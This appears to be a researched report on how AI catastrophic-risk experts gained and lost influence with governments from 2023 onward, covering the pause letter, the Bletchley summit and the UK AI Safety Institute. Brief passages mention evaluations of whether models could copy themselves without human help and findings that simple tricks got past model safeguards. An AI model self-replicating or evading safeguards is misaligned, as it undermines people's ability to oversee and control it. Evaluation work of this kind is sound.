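# The rise and fall of AI safety experts' influence on governments, 2023 to 2025

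## Who are the catastrophic-risk experts, and why should a crisis give them influence?

Catastrophic-risk experts, or AI safety experts, are researchers and policy specialists who worry mainly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass harm or escape human control. Few of them had much contact with governments before 2023. Their access grew greatly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they helped to shape a British government taskforce, a world summit, state institutes for testing AI models, a US executive order and parts of European Union law. From late 2024 they lost much of that access, most visibly around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and the change of administration in Washington.

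In the introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that governments facing problems they do not understand turn to networks of experts, often only after a crisis. ChatGPT caused something like a crisis, and the AI safety experts were something like a network. Because they later lost access to governments and a further run of shocks followed in 2026, the theory can be checked against both the rise and the fall of their influence.

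### The people

The best-known catastrophic-risk experts are machine-learning scientists who made their names in mainstream AI research: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science, and Hinton and Russell are among the senior advisers to its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Not every adviser is a catastrophic-risk expert. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan are also senior advisers, but catastrophe is not the main concern of either.

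Alignment researchers, a less famous group, work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Paul Christiano pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Geoffrey Irving helped develop "AI safety via debate", in which two systems argue against each other before a human judge. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the new government institutes in the United States and Britain recruited both men.

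Other experts specialise in policy. Jess Whittlestone, for example, worked at two Cambridge University research centres before she joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to a TIME profile from the months before the 2023 summit, she spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical details behind AI policy.

Many of these people have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, traces it to Oxford University in the 2010s, where it began as an approach to philanthropy and later turned to threats to humanity's long-term survival. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, found that the whole field has its roots in effective altruism, the study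 of existential risk, and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions now). They describe a network held together by web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Funding also helped, notably from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022, until his exchange went bankrupt that year. Bengio and Hinton, however, came to their worries from inside machine learning, so the experts should not be equated with the movement.

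### Access, influence and uptake

An expert can meet a minister without changing policy, so this report distinguishes access, influence and uptake. Experts have *access* when a government consults, appoints or invites them. They have *influence* when a government makes a decision it would not have made without them. *Uptake* means that a specific recommendation or idea appears in a government decision or text.

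Bengio's chairmanship is a clear case of access. He led the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Thirty governments, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated its advisory panel. But the role was limited, and the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), carries a notice that neither the report nor its panel endorses any particular policy. An expert can therefore hold one of the best positions in the field without changing any decision through it.

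The report itself may be an example of governments adopting an idea from AI researchers. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* called building consensus among an internationally representative group of experts a promising first step. Governments had no such group at the time but later convened one. They may not have got the idea from AI researchers, though, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had offered a model for decades.

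Influence is the hardest of the three to show. A typical claim, from the Daily Beast's hostile March 2024 article *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, is that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, heavily shaped President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. If the order would have read much the same without RAND, that is access or uptake. Showing influence requires some evidence of what officials would otherwise have written. Haas sets the same standard, asking researchers to identify the experts and their beliefs, trace what they did, and name the credible alternatives that their involvement ruled out. He also wants comparisons between countries where the experts were and were not active, and between the years before, during and after their involvement.

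### How the theory works

Haas's term for a network of this kind is an *epistemic community*. Its members are professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. They may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They share four things:

1. Values, which give them a reason to act for society's benefit.
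2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which outcomes.
3. Tests of validity, meaning the group's own standards for weighing and accepting knowledge in its field.
4. A policy aim, to which they apply their professional skills in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

For AI safety, the shared value might be that even a small chance of irreversible disaster justifies large sacrifices to avoid it. The causal belief would be that more capable systems, built with present methods, could become impossible to control. The tests would be experiments on AI models, and the policy aim would be for governments to examine the most capable models and restrain their developers where necessary.

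A group needs all four to count as an epistemic community. Economists as a whole share methods but not political commitments, so they are a profession, while a school of Keynesians within the profession can be an epistemic community. Unlike members of an interest group, Haas writes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

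The causal sequence starts with *uncertainty*. Haas uses the word for situations in which a state's success depends heavily on what other states choose and the consequences of acting can only be partly estimated. Raw data is of little use to leaders in that position. They want someone who can describe the process at work and say where it is likely to lead.

Experts provide *interpretation* by explaining causes and effects, and this can change what a government thinks its own interests are. They also draft policies and rule out options as unworkable, so ministers choose from fewer options. Experts are likely to have the most influence where the state is regulating an area for the first time and leaders have no firm views about it.

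*Institutionalisation* comes last. As officials ask experts for advice and delegate work to them, the experts take up posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, and their ideas become part of laws and routines. Haas and Emanuel Adler concluded in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), the special issue's closing article, that such groups keep their influence mainly through the institutions they help to create.

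A problem can be difficult without any of this happening. Leaders often fail to notice how little they understand, and organisations run on habit. Haas therefore claims that it often takes a crisis or shock to overcome inertia, by making policymakers doubt their grasp of an issue and look for help. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, give some idea of the inertia that AI safety experts faced. Scepticism was one of the four main themes in their interviews with people involved in governing emerging technologies, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission.

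A shock also disrupts ordinary politics for a while. Leaders cannot tell who their allies will be or which position will help them keep power, and standing procedures may stop working. This makes leaders unusually open to someone who offers an explanation.

Haas adds that the experts' own information can create the shock, as when a scientific finding reaches the news and alarms the public and politicians together. This complicates any test of his theory, because a crisis that experts help to create is not an independent cause of their influence. For 2023, a test has to separate the effect of ChatGPT, a commercial product, from the effect of the public warnings that followed it within months.

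### Why leaders might defer

Haas reports two schools of thought on what leaders do next. Scholars who draw on organisation theory expect leaders to seek information and defer to whoever can give credible technical advice, while those who draw on the study of politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves their existing goals or widens their coalition.

These accounts are hard to tell apart while the experts' advice fits the government's goals. On either account, a prime minister who wants his country to lead the world on AI safety will welcome AI safety experts. The accounts become easier to distinguish when the goals change but the evidence does not, which is roughly what happens when an election brings in a government with other priorities.

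Haas thinks experts can still matter under the political account. After a shock, a leader may not know what his own interests are, and experts may be the ones who tell him. He may consult them to justify a policy he has already chosen, to have someone to blame if it fails, or to buy time, and they may still move the policy towards goals he never had.

But Haas concedes that how far states follow expert networks still depends on how power is distributed among those states. Where the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis covering 2015 to 2024, Kalish (2025) applied the theory to AI safety in the United States and China. He found many of the attributes of an epistemic community but no lasting influence, which he put down to great-power competition. If he is right, the experts should have fared worst in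 those two countries and better in states with less of a stake in the race, but testing this would require studying other states as well.

### When experts persuade, and the doubts

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, gathered the findings of the research that followed Haas into a table of conditions. In brief:

| Type of condition | Experts are more persuasive when |
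|---|---|
| Scope | the issue is new, complex or politically salient, or leaders are unhappy with past policy |
| Political opportunity | they can reach all the necessary decision-makers and can anticipate what other players will want |
| Phase of policy | they shape the terms of the first debate rather than the decision itself, and work at the technical stage |
| Coalitions | rival networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims, and the experts share high professional norms and status |
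| Coherence of the field | respected numbers exist, the issue concerns natural rather than social systems, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions |

AI in early 2023 met the conditions in the first row about as well as any issue could. It meets those in the last row less well, because there is no agreed measure of catastrophic AI risk comparable to ozone layer measurements, and much of the danger depends on how companies and states behave.

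*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied some of these conditions to AI researchers nearly three years before ChatGPT. It judged that the issues were new and complex, that the researchers could reach top decision-makers in companies and governments, and that they were fairly united in wanting to take the effects of AI seriously. It also conceded that they had not won an international ban on military AI. The comparison is loose, because its "AI community" is much broader than the catastrophic-risk experts. Still, if several of the conditions held in 2020 and the experts gained influence with governments only in 2023, a shock could plausibly be what was missing.

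Cross lists five objections that critics have made to the theory. People who use it overstate experts' influence, because they assume easy access and overlook rivals who may be more convincing. Governments may be better than outside experts at handling a crisis. The experts may be serving their careers or their own country's interests. They may succeed only by bargaining as part of a political coalition, rather than by persuading others with their knowledge. And Haas never made clear which of the four features he says the experts share explains their influence. The objections about rivals and coalitions matter most for AI, because the experts had both well-funded allies and determined opponents, and either could account for a result that looks like the effect of expertise.

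Cross wants to keep the theory but repair it. She suggests that a community's influence depends on its internal cohesion, which one can judge from how it selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, and whether they share professional norms and a common culture. She also doubts the theory's account of crises, because she sees uncertainty as normal in international affairs and experts as always at work. A crisis may make leaders more likely to consult experts without making the experts more likely to change the decision. She adds that a group may need to have established itself before a crisis to get a hearing during one. On this view, the years of forums, fellowships and think-tank papers before 2022 would explain more of the AI safety experts' influence than the arrival of ChatGPT does.

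### Fading after success

A decline in influence need not be a defeat. A case in the special issue shows why. In the early 1980s most governments did not think of services such as banking, insurance or telecommunications as something countries trade, and their existing interests, if anything, seemed to favour protection. *Ideas, interests, and institutionalization* (Drake and Nicolaïdis, 1992) describes how a network of services experts changed this. The experts argued that cross-border services had the properties of trade and that removing barriers could benefit poor countries as well as rich ones. They put the subject on the agenda of the world trade talks that began in 1986 and supplied a range of policy options. The talks had produced a draft agreement by the time Drake and Nicolaïdis wrote.

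By then the experts had much less influence. Governments understood their interests and domestic industries had mobilised, so decisions depended more on power and bargaining. The experts mattered less because they had finished the part of the work that only they could do, not because they had been wrong or discredited.

Several members of the network had also been government insiders throughout. Geza Feketekuty, a leading thinker on the subject, was a counsellor to the US Trade Representative, and others worked for the European Commission and the secretariat of the trade talks. The network still lost its influence over the decisions, though the agreement preserved its idea. Cross disputes that influence has to fade this way, and thinks a cohesive community can move on to new issues. The trade case means that we can conclude little from AI experts' loss of access until we know what happened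 to their ideas.

### Six predictions

Writers disagree on whether AI safety experts are an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Ahmed and colleagues say that they are one coherent community, while Frazier says that nobody can define the group precisely. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". The field's tests of validity are also open to question. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found no independent verification of the central claim in any of them, though this is a very small sample and only one person coded it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, sets out wide agreement among AI researchers across the world on what to study, though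 not on what to legislate.

Haas's theory and the objections to it both imply claims about dates, posts and texts that can be checked against the record, even if the argument over what to call the group remains unsettled.

1. **Access jumps after a shock.** Invitations and appointments should cluster in the months after ChatGPT, although the experts had been making much the same case for years. A steady climb from well before 2022 would favour Cross over Haas.
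2. **Influence is greatest early.** The experts should leave a deeper mark on how governments first describe the problem than on the rules that survive bargaining with companies and ministries.
3. **Influence lasts where experts hold bureaucratic posts, or where laws and budgets carry their ideas.** Where it rests on one leader's invitation, it should end when that leader goes. An institute that kept its staff and money but dropped the experts' purpose would count against this.
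4. **Access shrinks when political goals change, even if the evidence has not.** This is what one should see if leaders defer only to advice that suits them. If they defer to credible advice as such, access should survive a change of government.
5. **The experts lose ground where counter-experts advise the same government.** Counter-experts are credentialed specialists who start from opposing premises, here that the catastrophic risks are speculative and innovation comes first. Decline should be slower where leaders hear no such rival.
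6. **A new shock brings the experts back.** The events of 2026 should have sent officials looking for advice again. If officials called the experts in and then decided as they would have done anyway, Cross was right to separate being consulted from having an effect.

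## How did ChatGPT bring these experts to governments in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By July 2023, Bengio and Russell were testifying to a US Senate subcommittee about regulating AI, and the British prime minister had put an investor who feared "God-like AI" in charge of a £100 million taskforce. In the months between, researchers published two open letters, Hinton left Google, and governments consulted the heads of AI companies before they consulted most of the independent experts.

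### What the experts had built before 2023

The experts were already loosely organised. *Activism by the AI Community* traces much of this organisation to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which led to a research agenda and an open letter on safe and beneficial AI that more than 8,000 people signed. A second conference, at Asilomar in California two years later, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Research centres also opened, including the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, both in 2016.

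Some governments had also taken advice from AI researchers before 2023. Members of the wider AI community contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, and 52 people from universities, civil society and industry sat on an expert group that advised the European Commission. But the Commission's group wrote general ethics guidelines rather than warnings about extinction.

### The pause letter and the white paper

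In March 2023 OpenAI followed ChatGPT with a more capable model, GPT-4. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had organised both conferences, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, outside audits, and public funding for safety research.

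Almost 32,000 people have signed the letter. Some early signatures turned out to be fake, and several researchers whose work the letter cited said they disagreed with it. No laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

Bengio co-signed the open letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. On the same day, British ministers presented Parliament with a white paper on AI policy, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which is a useful baseline for comparing later UK policy. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in her foreword that the government did not intend to legislate at first, because rushing to do so could place undue burdens on businesses. Instead of a new AI regulator, existing regulators would apply five general principles,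 such as fairness and transparency, with no new legal duty to do so.

Donelan's officials described large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as a sign of "transformative developments yet to come" and focused on what the models could do for the economy. A box on risk assessment in the middle of their long document also gives "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk that a central government team would monitor. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system able to do any intellectual task a person can.) So the idea was not new to Whitehall when ministers began to talk about existential threats that spring and made them a policy priority.

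### An investor's essay and a resignation

The investor was Ian Hogarth, co-author of the annual *State of AI* report and an early backer of more than 50 AI companies. In mid-April he published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). He described a dinner in London that February where a prominent researcher told him AGI was "possible from now onwards", and complained that a few private companies were making decisions for everyone. His research for the report's 2021 edition had found fewer than 100 people working on alignment across the main laboratories.

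Hogarth wanted legislators to hold hearings, question the heads of the laboratories under oath about when they expected to build such systems, and invite independent experts to cross-examine them. He said governments should control access to the most advanced computing hardware, and thought they had until the end of 2023 to start. He also wanted the riskiest work moved to an intergovernmental body modelled on Cern, the European particle physics laboratory. He was pessimistic, and expected that only a catastrophe would wake up the public and governments.

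At the start of May, Hinton left Google after a decade there, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had already told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. In April, Hogarth had placed his views somewhere between those of Bengio, who signed the pause letter, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who mocked it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the research behind modern AI.

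### Governments invite the companies first

Politicians in Washington and London held a series of meetings over the next three months.

| Date in 2023 | Host | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google) |
| 16 May | US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Altman, Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
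| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak | Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) |
| Mid-July | Harris | Consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders |
| 25 July | The same Senate subcommittee | Amodei, Bengio, Russell |

At the White House, officials asked the companies to be more open about their systems, and they discussed with the executives how to evaluate those systems and protect them from attack. The White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. President Biden dropped in and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society, as MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* reports. Haas's theory predicts that a leader who is unsure about an issue will make this kind of request. But Biden made it to executives with products to sell,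 and none of the independent experts was in the room.

The Senate hearing on 16 May included one signatory of the pause letter, Marcus, although he was known mainly for arguing that systems like ChatGPT are unreliable. Altman supported licensing for AI developers, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that he also wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Senators of both parties, among them the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, backed the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Some senators focused on risks other than extinction. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, pressed the witnesses on elections, consumer protection and company liability,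 according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

Sunak went further than the Americans. After he met the three laboratory heads, they said in a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government had set aside £100 million in April.

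By the July hearing, the mix of witnesses had changed, and two of the three were academics who feared catastrophe. Bengio asked for international coordination and far more public research on safety, and Russell asked for a regulator with the power to remove rule-breaking systems from the market. Amodei wanted a regime for testing and auditing new models.

### The extinction statement and the change of language in June

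On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leader of Meta signed. In a preamble, the organisers said they hoped a short statement would help because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

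The signatories of this statement did not ask anyone to stop anything. That made the statement much easier for executives to sign than the pause letter, and governments could welcome it without committing to a policy.

On 7 June, eight days after dozens of experts warned that AI could endanger humanity, the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. Its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited the warning. In *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak told technology companies on 12 June that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of "the most extreme risks of all". He added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised the government early or priority access to their models for safety research.

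Sunak also claimed that the taskforce's £100 million meant Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". This was the same money as in April, but he now described all of it as safety spending. Three weeks earlier, in Downing Street, he had presented the taskforce partly as a way to improve public services, with safety as a further task.

When asked that day whether he himself believed in an existential risk, Sunak was more careful. He talked about jobs and misuse, and then about risks that "some would call existential" (Hughes, 2023, *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*). Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement and advised the government on AI, was speaking alongside him.

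On 18 June, nine weeks after the essay, the government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build large AI models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He immediately put out a public call for AI specialists and safety researchers, which a reader copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, with a link to the application form, in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. Hogarth could now recruit from the forums and institutes of the previous decade.

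Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), saw a continuing move away from putting innovation first, while Hayward, in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still found the government "keenly light touch". Hayward was right about the law, since Sunak was still saying in late October that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The change since March was in what ministers talked about and whom they appointed.

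### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers who study the harms that AI already does, such as bias and error, objected from the start. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded to the pause letter by calling existentially dangerous AI "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues more broadly that in 2023 existential concerns "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control over AI, and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws.

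Hogarth had replied to Gebru's institute in his essay that present and future harms overlap, and that with billions of dollars going into AI it should be possible to tackle both at once. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued similarly when he published the extinction statement, and named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that governments also had to deal with.

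Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) find this reply too easy in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. But a longtermist who multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people will get a figure that outweighs any harm to people now. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ranks risks that way, but it has less force against the signatories of 2023, who asked for the risk of extinction to be treated as a priority alongside other large risks. A person can also fear extinction for the sake of people already alive.

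Whether existential risk crowded out other concerns depends on the country. It is hard to find evidence of this in Washington, where the White House listed civil rights and jobs among the risks from the first meeting. Harris also invited labour and civil rights leaders in July, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). The critics have a better case in London, since Sunak built his summit around the extreme risks and critics worried that industry would dominate the guest list. Harris's office helped to get civil society leaders invited, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Even so, British ministers had decided against early legislation in March, before they gave existential risk any prominence, so fear of extinction cannot have been their original reason, though it may have made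 the decision easier to keep.

### What was the shock?

Haas warned that experts can help create the crisis that brings them influence. In 2023, ChatGPT itself, the experts' warnings about it, and company heads' support for those warnings could each have alarmed governments.

ChatGPT got politicians' attention. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May Senate hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had drafted, according to Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the first U.S. Senate hearing* (2023). Earlier warnings, made without such a product to point to, had achieved little. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011. Yet the British white paper, published four months after ChatGPT, presented language models chiefly as an opportunity. White papers take months to draft, so the timing may overstate how little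 ChatGPT changed ministers' priorities, but seeing the product was evidently not enough to make them put catastrophic risks first.

Some observers credit the warnings. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until the pause letter in March. Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. The pause letter and Hinton's resignation fit the dates better than the extinction statement, which appeared six days after Sunak's joint statement with the executives mentioned existential threats. The extinction statement did give ministers a warning they could cite when they announced the summit.

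The Center for AI Safety quoted a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The poll came before the extinction statement, so the statement did not create that worry. But without an equivalent figure from before ChatGPT, we cannot tell how much the worry had grown since its release.

The effect of the company heads is the hardest to isolate, because they were in Downing Street on the day the phrase "existential threats" entered the joint statement and signed the experts' warning the following week. None of the three had signed the pause letter, and its main demand, a moratorium, was not met. That suggests their support mattered, but any government would have found a moratorium harder to accept than the warning's sentence about priorities, with or without the executives.

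American and British leaders saw the same chatbot, read the same letters and met Altman and Amodei in the same month. Biden's officials kept talking mainly about rights, jobs and security, but by October Sunak was warning that humanity "could lose control of AI completely". Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that the prime minister chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. Critics thought he was courting technology companies and looking for a role for Britain after Brexit. On either explanation, ChatGPT got the experts a hearing, but Sunak took up their main concern because it also suited his plans for Britain.

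## What did they build in the British government, and what became of it?

When Hogarth arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join in April. Within five months, Hogarth had built a research team for the £100 million taskforce, and Sunak had turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The institute still exists in late 2026, with a different name and under its third prime minister. But Parliament has not passed the law on frontier models that Labour promised in 2024.

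### The taskforce

Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that he wanted a "start-up inside government". The report came out on 7 September, the day the taskforce changed its name from the Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth reported to the prime minister, but the department's most senior civil servant remained accountable for the money, and the usual Treasury controls applied. Sunak released Ollie Ilott, who had run his domestic private office and knew how Downing Street worked, to direct the civil service side.

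Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to test new models, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". He gave two examples of risks, both to national security. A model that approached human ability at writing software could make cyberattacks easier, and one that was good at biology could help someone make a biological weapon.

The advisory board reflected this. Bengio and Christiano sat on it with three national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; a deputy national security adviser; and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two members were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and the vice-chair, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was helping to organise Sunak's summit.

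For its partners the taskforce drew heavily on organisations that catastrophic-risk experts had founded:

- ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help.
- Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, and a team at RAND were to work on the same agenda.
- Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was to help the taskforce reach the wider scientific community before the summit.
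- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to help govern AI, came from outside that circle.

Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, who led an alignment research group at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the summit. Other recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's centre at Berkeley.

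Hogarth measured the team's growth in years of experience at the frontier of AI. Rajkumar had three years, and eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived the team had more than 50 in total. At the end of October, Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), gave totals of 150 years and 11 partner organisations. This measure makes a small team sound large, since ten people with five years each have 50 years between them. The number of researchers is a plainer measure. In May 2024 the institute that followed had just over 30 technical researchers, which was still fast growth for a civil service that had to compete with AI companies' salaries.

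The Citizens, a campaign group, objected to the choice of recruits and published a list of their connections before the summit. Krueger had received more than $1 million from funders linked to effective altruism, Google had given millions to Bengio's institute, and Hassabis had invested in Clifford's company. The group asked why the government had not chosen researchers "with a different outlook", and blamed big technology companies and effective altruism for a summit agenda that put a distant apocalypse ahead of present harms.

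The connections were real, but the campaigners did not identify any decision that those connections had changed. They also said little about the intelligence and security officials who held three of the board's seven seats and had no obvious stake in Google or effective altruism. Later events have supported the complaint about conflicts of interest more than the one about philosophy. Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

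### The summit at Bletchley Park

Sunak held his summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. Harris represented the United States, Ursula von der Leyen the European Commission, and a vice-minister of science China. Altman, Elon Musk and other company heads attended, along with Bengio and Russell. The AI Now Institute, one of the sharpest critics of the focus on existential risk, also took part. But more than 100 unions, charities and academics had complained in an open letter that Sunak was giving too little room to the workers and communities already affected by AI.

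Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and listed the difficulty of aligning models with human intentions among the causes of danger. Seven months after a white paper that barely mentioned existential risk, the British government had persuaded rival powers to sign a text that included the experts' account of the dangers, though it did not use the word "extinction".

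The signatories promised much less about what to do. They agreed to identify risks together and to build a shared scientific understanding of them. The summit also commissioned the review of the science that became the International AI Safety Report. The declaration sets no limits on training, requires no licensing and creates no new regulator. It also mentions present harms such as bias and threats to privacy, but the signatories set up nothing to deal with them.

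On the second day, a smaller group made a more practical agreement. Eleven signatories and the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). China did not sign. The agreement was voluntary, so companies could refuse to hand over a model without breaking any rule. Three years later, British ministers still had to negotiate for access to new models.

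### From taskforce to institute, and on to Seoul

At the summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* records its founding mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This aim is unusual for a government body, and it suits people who expect AI to improve suddenly and governments to notice too late.

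In February 2024 the institute published a list of the tests it was developing, and in April it ran them on models that were already public. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of the models' safeguards, and their ability to act autonomously. Even simple tricks got past the safeguards. The models supplied knowledge that a user could use to cause harm in some subjects, but struggled in others. The institute had also tested one frontier model before its release, when the developer could still fix any problems the testers found.

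Hogarth reported these results in May, along with the release of Inspect, a free software tool for running such tests, and plans for an office in San Francisco. By then Geoffrey Irving had joined the team as a research director. In the same report, Hogarth explained the government's AI strategy, one principle of which was that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". Sunak's ministers saw the institute as a reason to wait, since it would measure the risks first and Parliament could decide later whether they called for a law.

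South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models. They also agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The experts had wanted governments to set such limits, but the agreement left the companies to set their own.

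The governments' main achievement in Seoul was to agree on an international network of institutes like the British one. Hogarth hoped that the members would divide up research and testing, and that companies would find it simpler to deal with a network than with each country in turn. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counts seven other institutes, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India, and judges that only the British one has ample resources. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries had similar bodies by November 2026, often set up with British help.

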